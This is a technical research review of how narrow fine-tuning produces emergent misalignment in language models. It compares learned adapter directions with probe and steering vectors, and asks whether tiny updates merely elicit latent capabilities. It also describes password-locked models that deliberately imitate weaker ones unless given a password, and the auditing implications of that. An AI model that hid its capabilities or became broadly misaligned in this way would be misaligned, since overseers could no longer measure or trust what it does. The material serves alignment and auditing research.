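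Drake and Eberstadt found an exception with insecure code. Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after LoRA training, but only 0.3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning on the same data. A rank-one LoRA also shifted the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning shifted them slightly away from it. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in more than 20 percent of answers.

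Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by arguing that insecure code is far from the open questions in the model's representations, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding task directly, without the persona shortcut. This explanation is compatible with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained only on advice. However, Drake and Eberstadt studied one model family, and some of their results come from a single training run.

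The position of the update mattered more than its size. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs such as home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in 48 of 50 comparisons across five models. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a change near the end of the network has fewer later computations to affect.

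The number of later computations that can respond to a direction is at most part of the explanation for how far a behaviour spreads, because two other results from the same experiments are hard to explain this way. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread to other subjects about equally whether training changed the first or the last layers. When steering vectors replaced weight training, unsafe answers were most common with vectors in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

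## Do learned directions match contrastive and probe directions?

Learned directions often have low cosine similarity with contrastive and probe directions for the same behaviour. In the best-studied case, the write vector of a misaligning rank-one adapter had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the contrastive vector for misalignment, although later layers made their effects more alike. A low cosine at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two directions have different effects. Some mismatches come from comparing a direction that detects a behaviour with one that causes it.

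### What to compare with what

A rank-one adapter's read vector a works like a probe direction, and its write vector b works like a steering vector. It is therefore natural to compare a with a probe direction and b with a contrastive vector.

The two vectors in a comparison must also belong to the same space. For an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B's down matrix, b has 4,096 entries, like a contrastive vector for the residual stream, but a has 14,336 because it reads the MLP's hidden units. A probe p trained on the MLP's output Wz can be compared with a by converting it to Wᵀp, because p · (Wz) = (Wᵀp) · z. On an up or gate matrix, a has 4,096 entries and b has 14,336.

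Even a read vector that works well as a detector may not match a probe. LoRA initializes the read vector a with random values and training adds to them, so the trained vector still contains its random start, which lowers its cosine similarity with every probe. Subtracting the initial values before comparing avoids this problem.

Plain gradient descent adds to a a sum of the inputs z, each weighted by −(b · g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. The weight is positive if adding b to the output at that token would lower the loss, and negative if it would raise the loss. Early in training, the learned part of a should therefore look more like a difference between two averages than like the weights of a well-trained classifier.

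### Why a good detector can point away from the cause

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference using classifiers that read brain activity from several sensors. The paper calls a classifier's weights a filter, and the direction in which the signal changes the measurements a pattern. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). But when the signal rises by 1, only the first sensor's reading changes, so the pattern is (1, 0).

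In a less extreme example, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both have the covariance matrix

Σ = [ 1.02  −0.30 ; −0.30  0.15 ].

The mean difference points along (1, 0), but the best linear detector is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees away (cosine 0.45). With a threshold halfway between the classes, the first coordinate alone misclassifies about 7 percent of cases, while the detector misclassifies about 1 percent. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so including it in the detector cancels some of that noise.

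Haufe and colleagues convert a filter w into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, Σ(1, 2) = (0.42, 0), which points along the mean difference. Using the covariance of both classes together changes only the length of this vector. A probe and a contrastive vector can therefore point in quite different directions even if both are computed correctly from the same examples.

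This doesn't show that the pattern steers better. If a later layer reads the signal in the heartbeat example as x₁ − x₂, a step of length 1 raises the reading by 1.41 along the filter and by 1 along the pattern. But the step along the filter also changes the recorded heartbeat, which other parts of the model may use. The better direction depends on what the later layers read and how much side effects matter, so finding it takes an experiment.

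### Measuring the gap in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a whole range of directions between the detector and the mean difference Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a detector and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0 gives (1, 2) and λ = 1 gives (1, 0.26).

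To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Without this step, a direction could seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

The best detectors ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. For steering, the best directions were always closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect.

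The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 percent more effect on new examples. But when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detecting and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. They computed the detectors from a formula, so the exact figures may not hold for probes trained by gradient descent.

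The detectors had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, close to the 0.45 in the two-dimensional example. If only the part of a detector along the mean difference affected behaviour, its cosine and permitted strength would predict how well it steers. For truthfulness, this predicts 38 percent of the mean difference's effect in Llama, where the measured value was 21 percent; 33 percent in Qwen, where it was 25 percent; and 33 percent in Gemma, where it was 64 percent. The cosine is a rough guide in Llama and Qwen and a poor one in Gemma.

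Contrastive vectors can also detect a property without causing the desired behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. The model usually made up an answer, even though a probe could separate invented from real entities perfectly. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. The vector contrasts two kinds of question, so it needn't contain whatever makes the model refuse.

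Galeone and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.12 between a detection direction and a refusal direction, with values up to 0.20 in other models. They interpret this as a small but real alignment, because the chance level is 0.02. But they built each direction by averaging the output vocabulary rows of a few words and subtracting the average for a few others, and the two directions share some words. Both add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The consistency between models may therefore come mostly from using the same word lists.

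They conclude that such a cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different predictor, based on how well the output vocabulary matrix already decodes the concept from the activations. It argues that mean differences fail when the direction separating the classes doesn't line up with that matrix, even if a nonlinear probe can detect the concept. This reasoning is easiest to justify near the end of the network, where few nonlinear steps remain.

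### Nine adapters and one misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with trained adapters in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned with nine rank-one adapters, then computed a contrastive vector from the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a typical way to compute such a vector from one misaligned and one aligned answer to each of 50 prompts. The method first averages the residual stream within each answer, so that long answers don't count more than short ones. But misaligned answers may also differ from aligned ones in subject and style, and the vector will include those differences.

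Soligo and colleagues then removed the direction from the activations of other fine-tuned models:

h → h − (v̂ · h) v̂,

where v̂ is the contrastive vector scaled to length 1. In one transfer, this cut misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 percent, a drop of 78 percent. The direction also worked on models trained with different data and with adapters of higher rank, so it isn't specific to the nine adapters it came from.

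From the activations of the nine adapters, Soligo and colleagues found that six contributed to misalignment in general and two were specific to the subject of the training data. An average direction for the whole model can hide this difference. There is also less reason to expect the write vectors of the two specialised adapters to match a contrastive vector for general misalignment.

But the write vector of a single misaligning adapter didn't match the contrastive vector either, with a cosine of 0.04. The effects of the two became more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40 of 48. Neither vector was trained to imitate the other, so this is some evidence that later layers turn different inputs into a common representation of misalignment. Even at layer 40, though, only 18 percent of the squared length of each change lies along the direction of the other.

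The method used to compute the contrastive vector may explain part of the mismatch. If the aligned and misaligned answers both come from a model with the adapter switched on, the adapter adds some multiple of b to the activations for each. Suppose the average multiple is 5 on misaligned answers and 4.8 on aligned ones. Subtracting then leaves only 0.2b of the adapter's contribution, even though the adapter may be what makes the model misaligned. Running the model on the same text with and without the adapter and subtracting the activations would give an exact multiple of b at the point where the adapter adds its output.

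In the removal experiments, projecting v̂ out of a write vector whose cosine with v̂ is 0.04 removes only 0.16 percent of the vector's squared length. This leaves the adapter's own output almost unchanged, so if removing v̂ at every layer stops the misalignment, it must do so mainly by removing the v̂ component that later layers produce.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something similar in the same Qwen model. He extracted a small set of persona directions from the original model before any harmful training. To avoid differences in wording, he had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one. Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Applying the same projection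 to the weight gradients left misalignment at about 27 percent. This would be expected if weight changes that avoid these directions can still produce activations along them through later computation. However, projecting the directions out of the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, as well as preventing its spread to other subjects.

### How low is a cosine of 0.04?

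Qwen2.5-14B has a width of 5,120. The cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√5120, or 0.014. A cosine of 0.04 is therefore nearly three standard deviations above zero.

But activations vary much more along some directions than others. If two vectors come independently from a distribution with mean zero and covariance C, their typical cosine is about

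√(tr C²) / tr C,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the variance is the same in all 5,120 directions, this gives 0.014 again. If a single direction holds 10 percent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, it gives 0.10.

Nadaf reports a measured baseline of 0.11 for directions in this model and 0.90 for directions from separately trained misaligned versions. The 0.90 is clearly meaningful, but 0.04 is below the baseline. However, write vectors come from a different distribution than activations, so neither 0.014 nor 0.11 is quite the right standard. A better standard would be the cosine between the contrastive vector and the write vectors of adapters trained on unrelated tasks.

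The same problem affects comparisons of several directions at once. Nadaf extracted four persona directions for each of four subjects and measured how much these sets overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random directions. But sets of style directions, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more, at 0.801, so an overlap hundreds of times the random value is not unusual for real contrasts. The shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, which is more informative than the comparison with random directions.

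Two vectors with a very low cosine can also share the part that produces their effect. Suppose the vectors are s + u₁ and s + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular to s and to each other, and only s affects later layers. Both vectors then have the same effect. But if each u is k times as long as s, their cosine is 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 0.04 for k = 5.

The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that applying any invertible matrix to the final context vectors, and a compensating one to the output vocabulary vectors, leaves every probability unchanged. Such a change can turn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71. This argument applies only to the final vectors. Earlier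 in the network, RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean length, so most changes of coordinates would alter the model.

Park and colleagues propose a different way to measure angles, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. Their version is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where γ is the output vocabulary row of a randomly chosen token. It also relates detectors to steering vectors. An ideal steering vector raises the measurement of its own concept and leaves the others unchanged, so it must be perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the directions that measure them. If (1, 0) measures whether the text is in French and (1, 1) measures whether it is about a woman, the steering vector for French is (1, −1). Its ordinary cosine with the French detector is only 0.71, although the two belong to the same concept. In general, a measuring direction γ̄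 has the steering direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

It is unclear how much the causal inner product helps in practice. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the experimental evidence, arguing that the reported right angles occur almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. If so, a value near zero under the causal inner product is no better evidence that two concepts are unrelated than a low ordinary cosine.

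### Different vectors with the same effect

Different vectors can have the same effect. In the most extreme example, more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors make a small Qwen model write code. The first was a code-writing vector added at layer 8. Gradient descent then adjusted each new vector until it produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the original on one prompt, while a projection after each step kept it orthogonal to all the earlier vectors. The effect carried over to other prompts.

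No single direction can be close to all of these vectors. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 0.035. A small component along a shared direction doesn't seem to explain their effect either, even though most of the new vectors were longer than the original, which would make such a component larger. Averaging the vectors would preserve that component, but the average of the first 20 led to an ordinary refusal instead of code. The average of the first two sometimes produced code, and the average of the first three didn't. Averages did produce code after they were rescaled to make up for the length lost in averaging, which suggests that the later layers respond nonlinearly to a large enough vector in any of these directions.

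The search also made the vectors agree at layer 16 by design, so that agreement isn't independent evidence that the network tends to merge different directions. The cosine of 0.42 between the downstream effects in the misalignment experiment is more informative about this, though much lower.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's inputs and outputs don't determine a unique steering vector. Adding orthogonal perturbations to a vector barely changed its effect across several models and traits. Wang and colleagues' hidden-city experiments fit this, since the trained vectors worked despite low cosines with one another and with the difference vector. But when Sinii and colleagues retrained reasoning vectors under the same orthogonality constraint, each new vector did worse than the last.

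### A fair comparison

A fair comparison uses vectors from the same layer and the same site, such as the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream, and derived from the same kind of examples. Contrasting harmful with harmless questions may give a different vector from contrasting harmful with harmless answers, and an adapter trained on answers should be expected to match only the vector from answers.

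The length and sign of b are meaningful only together with a, so the vector to compare is b times the average adapter activation on the relevant text. One can then scale the contrastive vector to the same length or, as Sadeghi and Becker did, adjust both vectors to have the same effect on unrelated text. The second method is fairer if the model is more sensitive to one of the vectors.

Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how high a cosine one could reasonably expect. In the model with a shared part s and separate parts u, suppose vectors from different seeds have a cosine of 0.25 with one another. Even a perfect estimate of s would have a cosine of only √0.25 = 0.5 with each of them. Averaging the vectors from nine seeds would raise this to 0.87, because the separate parts partly cancel. If the averaged vector still has a low cosine with the contrastive vector, random variation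 between runs is no longer a good explanation.

The next step is to add each vector separately to the original model, record the average shift it causes at every later layer, and compare the shifts. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline, since any large disturbance may cause some of the same shifts. It also helps to compare the shifts on prompts unlike those used to compute the contrastive vector.

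Cross-ablation tests whether the behaviour produced by one method depends on the direction found by the other. It removes the contrastive direction from the adapted model's activations, and the adapter's write direction b from the activations of a model steered with the contrastive vector. Removing b from the adapted model proves little if done at the point where the adapter writes, because that switches off a rank-one adapter completely. Removing the contrastive direction from the adapted model only at that layer, and then at all later layers, shows whether the behaviour depends on the adapter's output or on what later layers compute from it.

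Ablation experiments need a control that removes random directions, or directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the contrastive one. They also need a check on the quality of the text. The usual test for emergent misalignment doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so an ablation that damages the model can appear to remove the misalignment.

The table gives the most likely interpretation of four possible results, where "high" and "low" are relative to the baselines.

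| Cosine at the site | Cosine of later shifts | Does removing the contrastive direction stop the trained behaviour? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Training found roughly the contrastive direction |
| Low | High | Yes, if removed at later layers | Different directions lead to the same later representation |
| High | High | No | The behaviour also depends on the part that the vectors don't share |
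| Low | Low | No | The two methods probably rely on different mechanisms |

The misalignment adapter comes closest to the second row, but the cosine of 0.42 later in the model, at layer 40, is only moderately high. Interpreting it requires knowing how similar the shifts from unrelated vectors would be at that layer.

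## What does it show that a behaviour needs so few parameters?

Many researchers infer from a small update that fine-tuning taught the model nothing new. The inference has three steps:

1. A small update carries little information.
2. The trained behaviour is complex, so specifying it takes a lot of information.
3. Therefore most of that information was already in the base model.

Morris and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by about 5 points, to nearly 82 percent, by training a single parameter. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95 percent. Recovery follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows, across several kinds of task and families of models.

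Such an update is far too small to list the right step for every problem, yet it also helps on new problems. It can only change a general tendency, and the frozen model has to work out what that tendency means for each problem. In terms of description length,

bits for the trained model ≤ bits for the base model + bits for the recipe + bits for the trained numbers.

If the behaviour takes a million bits to specify and the 13 trained numbers hold 208 bits, the rest of the information must come from the base model and the training recipe.

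### What the parameter count leaves out

The inequality is correct, but the parameter count covers only its last term. Suppose someone fully fine-tunes a model with weights W, stores the weight change ΔW, and then trains one number α in W + αΔW. Setting α to 1 recovers the entire gain with one parameter, even if the model learned the behaviour from scratch during full fine-tuning. The information is in ΔW, which holds billions of numbers.

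TinyLoRA avoids this problem because its directions come from the base model's weights and random numbers. Searching over settings still adds a little information. Keeping the best of 1,024 random seeds adds at most 10 bits, and Morris and colleagues' choice among seven learning rates adds at most 2.8 bits.

The argument is much weaker for larger adapters. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, a rank-one LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B could store millions of bits, which is more than enough capacity to teach the model something new. Petrov and colleagues' toy model learned a new computation, the double histogram, through rank-one adapters.

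Even if a very small update produces a behaviour, the base model may not have had that behaviour ready to use. The 22-byte Python program `print(sorted(input()))` sorts the characters in a line of text with a built-in function. The 28-byte expression `all(n%i for i in range(2,n))` tests whether n is prime, which no built-in Python function does, by using remainders and a loop. Both are about as long as the 26-byte update with 13 parameters. A small update to a language model could likewise call up a skill the model already has or combine existing parts into a new one.

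### Measuring information instead of parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information training extracts from its data. The model predicts each training answer before learning from it, and the less likely it thought the answer, the more bits the answer costs. Excess description length (EDL) adds up these costs and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

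EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer i under the weights θᵢ₋₁, just before the model trains on that answer, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four answers are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the average loss on new answers after training is 0.5 bits, the EDL is 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits. If the answers are random, the EDL stays near zero no matter how long the model trains, because nothing it memorises helps with new examples.

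A yes-or-no answer can supply 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024, but on average it can supply at most 1 bit. Donoway and colleagues write that the average can be higher, which appears to be a mistake.

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) uses EDL to compare elicitation with teaching. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, often a few bits from a single example.

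The measurements also show why a parameter count is a poor substitute for measuring how much a model learned. According to Donoway and colleagues, adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the task is elicitation, and at 1 bit or more when it is teaching. Eliciting a 1,000-bit skill at 0.01 bits per parameter therefore takes 100,000 parameters, the same number as teaching a 100,000-bit skill at 1 bit per parameter, although the model learns a hundred times as much in the second case.

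EDL is limited because it depends on the training algorithm and because Donoway and colleagues have developed it only for supervised training, but the most striking small updates come from reinforcement learning.

### How complex is the change?

Training may make only a simple change to a model, even when the task is as complex as solving competition problems. Opening the answer with "To" accounts for about three quarters of the gain from one last-layer vector, and much of TinyLoRA's gain comes from choosing tokens less randomly. The base model already had the ability in these cases, and a better prompt or greedy decoding would have shown this without training.

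An improvement from so few parameters is evidence of a hidden ability in the base model only if the improvement remains when the base model gets the best available prompt, answer format and decoding. For EDL, Donoway and colleagues similarly recommend scoring only the answer tokens, so that learning the layout doesn't count.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Researchers draw at least three conclusions from a successful small adapter, and its success supports them very unequally.

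| Conclusion | Support from the adapter's success | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The capability was latent in the base model | Strong, if the update is tiny, its directions don't come from a trained model, and the baseline is fair | Tests of what the base model can do, and of models that lack the skill |
| Full fine-tuning uses the same mechanism | Weak, because the adapter shows only that one route exists | A comparison of the two trained models' weights and activations |
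| The learned direction represents the behaviour | Weak, because a direction can trigger a behaviour without representing it | Tests of what the direction responds to and what happens without it |

### Can the base model already solve the problems?

Regardless of the size of any update, we can test whether a capability was latent in the base model by sampling many answers from that model. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its expected pass@1 is 2 percent and its expected pass@256 is 99.4 percent.

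Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the Minerva problems than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes correct answers more likely without adding new reasoning abilities, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

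A model can guess a correct numerical answer if it gets enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The researchers also tested code generation, where guessing a program that passes every unit test is nearly impossible.

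By contrast, training models on a stronger model's answers (distillation) let them solve problems that their base models hadn't solved.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. They cite studies with more favourable results, which checked the reasoning as well as the answer or trained for longer. Each round of their own method samples up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model can solve, trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 over five models was 9.8 points above the base models. With reinforcement learning but no teacher, it was 0.5 points below them.

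This supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning more than it contradicts them. The method adds a teacher, and they had already found that learning from a teacher can extend what a model solves. But it needs only about 60 teacher solutions, so its gains could also be elicitation. Pass@256 can't rule that out, because a base model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

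The dispute is partly about what "latent" means. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has the ability in one sense, but it is of little use to anyone who can't recognise the correct answer. Reinforcement learning that raises the rate to 60 percent makes the model much more useful, even though it adds nothing to pass@k at very large k. The trained model can also score lower on pass@k simply because its answers vary less. There is fairly good evidence so far that short runs of ordinary reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely. The evidence is weaker for long runs, and mixed even for short ones, since Yin and colleagues found that pass@32 fell on one AIME contest and rose on the next.

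### Does full fine-tuning work the same way?

A small adapter can match full fine-tuning's accuracy while changing the weights in a different way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training, in LLaMA2-7B and the older RoBERTa. LoRA created what they call intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder if

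maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. Such a vector isn't outside the space of the old ones. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the old vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

In LLaMA2-7B, LoRAs with ranks up to at least 256 had intruders among each matrix's top ten singular vectors. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did a rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics. This is probably partly because low-rank changes are concentrated in fewer directions. A weight change with a total size (Frobenius norm) of 64 adds 1 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 4,096 of them. A rank-one change of the same size adds all 64 in one direction, which can be comparable to the matrix's largest singular values.

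The difference in the weights affected behaviour too. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the intruders after training, the models predicted ordinary text much better and lost little accuracy on the trained task. So the intruders cause side effects that full fine-tuning doesn't produce in the same way, but they contribute little to the task. LoRA and full fine-tuning could still share the mechanism that does the task. Gröger and colleagues' results support this, since a constant shift made up about four fifths of the change with either method. Drake and Eberstadt's results are evidence against it, since LoRA training on insecure code produced broad misalignment in a model where full fine-tuning hardly did.

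Studies of reasoning models add evidence about what training reuses. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They fed the same reasoning transcripts to Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek R1. For each model, they averaged layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step and subtracted the overall average.

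The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the vector from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, perhaps doubt about the last step, and distillation seems to have connected it to a new response. But the transcripts came from the distilled model, and representing signs that the writer is about to reconsider would help any model predict such text.

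"Latent" can thus refer to a representation without the behaviour that later uses it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models can also carry out the reasoning steps. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained one steering vector per category to produce that step in the base model. In the hybrid model, the base model writes the text. Wherever the thinking model would choose a different token, its activations determine which category's vector is applied to the base model, and a small network sets the vector's strength.

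When guided by models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap on three mathematics benchmarks. For guidance from distilled models, the abstract reports 11 percent, although the plain mean of the results is 8.5. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, where the base model scored about 69 percent and the hybrid scored 95.5 percent when guided by a model trained with reinforcement learning, but 78.4 percent when guided by a distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

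In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the method's choice of categories with a random one cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing its vectors with random ones made accuracy worse than the base model's. So the choice of category and the direction of the vectors both matter.

The recovery figures may still be too high. Venhoff and colleagues measured 71.5 percent on GSM8K for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Zeng and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues both got about 88 percent. With the higher baseline, recovery on that test would fall from 88 percent to about 50. The hybrid also depends on the trained model throughout. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering 5 to 12 percent of the tokens conveys too little information to dictate the answers. But in a 500-token answer with 6 percent of its tokens steered, 30 choices among 15 categories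 can carry 117 bits, more than enough to encode a number. Sparse steering therefore doesn't rule out that the vectors supply the answers, though this calculation doesn't show that they do.

Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion about distillation is also hard to reconcile with the rank-one adapter that Ward and colleagues trained on R1's transcripts, which recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning. If imitating R1 installs new mechanisms, a rank-one adapter on every matrix can install them, and its small size is no evidence that it only brings out existing abilities. If the adapter did only bring out existing abilities, the low recovery for distilled models may reflect a weakness in the category vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues accept. The two conclusions could both be right if training on 1,000 transcripts brings out existing abilities while much longer distillation adds new ones.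 Ward and colleagues expect that models trained on larger datasets learn circuits their adapter lacks.

### Does the learned direction represent the behaviour?

The experiment with randomly chosen parameters shows that this conclusion is distinct from the claim that the capability was latent. If changing almost any small set of parameters can produce a skill, the skill was probably already in the base model, but there is no particular reason to treat one set as representing it. Different steering vectors can have the same effect for similar reasons.

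A learned vector may work like a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password restores the whole capability, but nobody could learn how the model does the task by studying the password.

The backtracking vector shows that a direction can trigger a behaviour without reliably tracking when it occurs. Ward, Lin and colleagues found the vector active throughout the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and inactive at some points where it did. They suspect that it is one of several signals. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though adding the vector had a much stronger effect. The noise result makes it more likely that the rank-one adapter's steering result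 was also a reaction to a large disturbance.

### What this means for audits

An auditor can't judge how much a weight change affects behaviour from its size. Training thirteen numbers can change a model's mathematics scores, and a single rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. Counting the changed weights could overstate or understate a change, because TinyLoRA spreads a few trained numbers over every matrix, while an adapter on one matrix leaves the rest of the model identical. Auditors therefore need to test the behaviour of every modified model, however small the modification.

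Small updates are also easy to share. Anyone who has the base model and the training code can rebuild Morris and colleagues' trained model from 26 bytes, which fit in a text message. If a published model has a dangerous latent capability, restricting access to the fine-tuned versions would do little to contain it. Donoway and colleagues similarly argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information.

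Developers who want to know what a model could do should therefore test it after fine-tuning as well as with prompts. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out a capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the training setup may be at fault. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods on models with capabilities hidden behind a password. Fine-tuning worked best, prompting with examples worked moderately well, and activation steering wasn't effective. So a steering vector's failure to bring out a capability is also poor evidence that the model lacks it.

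### Controls that would strengthen the inference

The most useful control is to train an update of the same form and size on a model that lacks the skill. If that update also produces the skill, the small number of parameters is little evidence about what the first model could do before training.

| Control | Result that supports elicitation |
|---|---|
| Train the same update on a model that lacks the skill | The update fails |
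| Teach that model the skill by other means, then train the update again | A small update now works |
| Replace the answers or rewards with random ones | The gain disappears |
| Give the untrained model the best prompt, format and decoding | A clear gap remains |
| Repeat with other random directions and report every attempt | Most of them work |
| Test on problems written after the base model's release | The gain persists |

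Donoway and colleagues preview results for two of these controls. Teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Shuffling the answers brought the EDL close to zero. The first result is stronger evidence because the experiment changes what the model knows while keeping the task the same.

In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 transcripts from R1 substantially improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such transcripts. A rank-one LoRA was also enough for the 32B model, so its advantage didn't come from having more parameters to train. This fits the idea that the larger model already had much of the ability. But larger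 models may also learn new things from fewer examples, and comparing models of different sizes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A cleaner test would use two models of the same size, trained on the same text except that examples of the skill are removed from one model's data. Password-locked models could provide the opposite check, since their makers know the capability is present and can measure how few parameters it takes to unlock it.

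None of these controls would show that full fine-tuning uses the same mechanism as the adapter. To test this, researchers could remove the adapter's write direction from the fully fine-tuned model's activations and check whether the trained behaviour disappears while other abilities remain.
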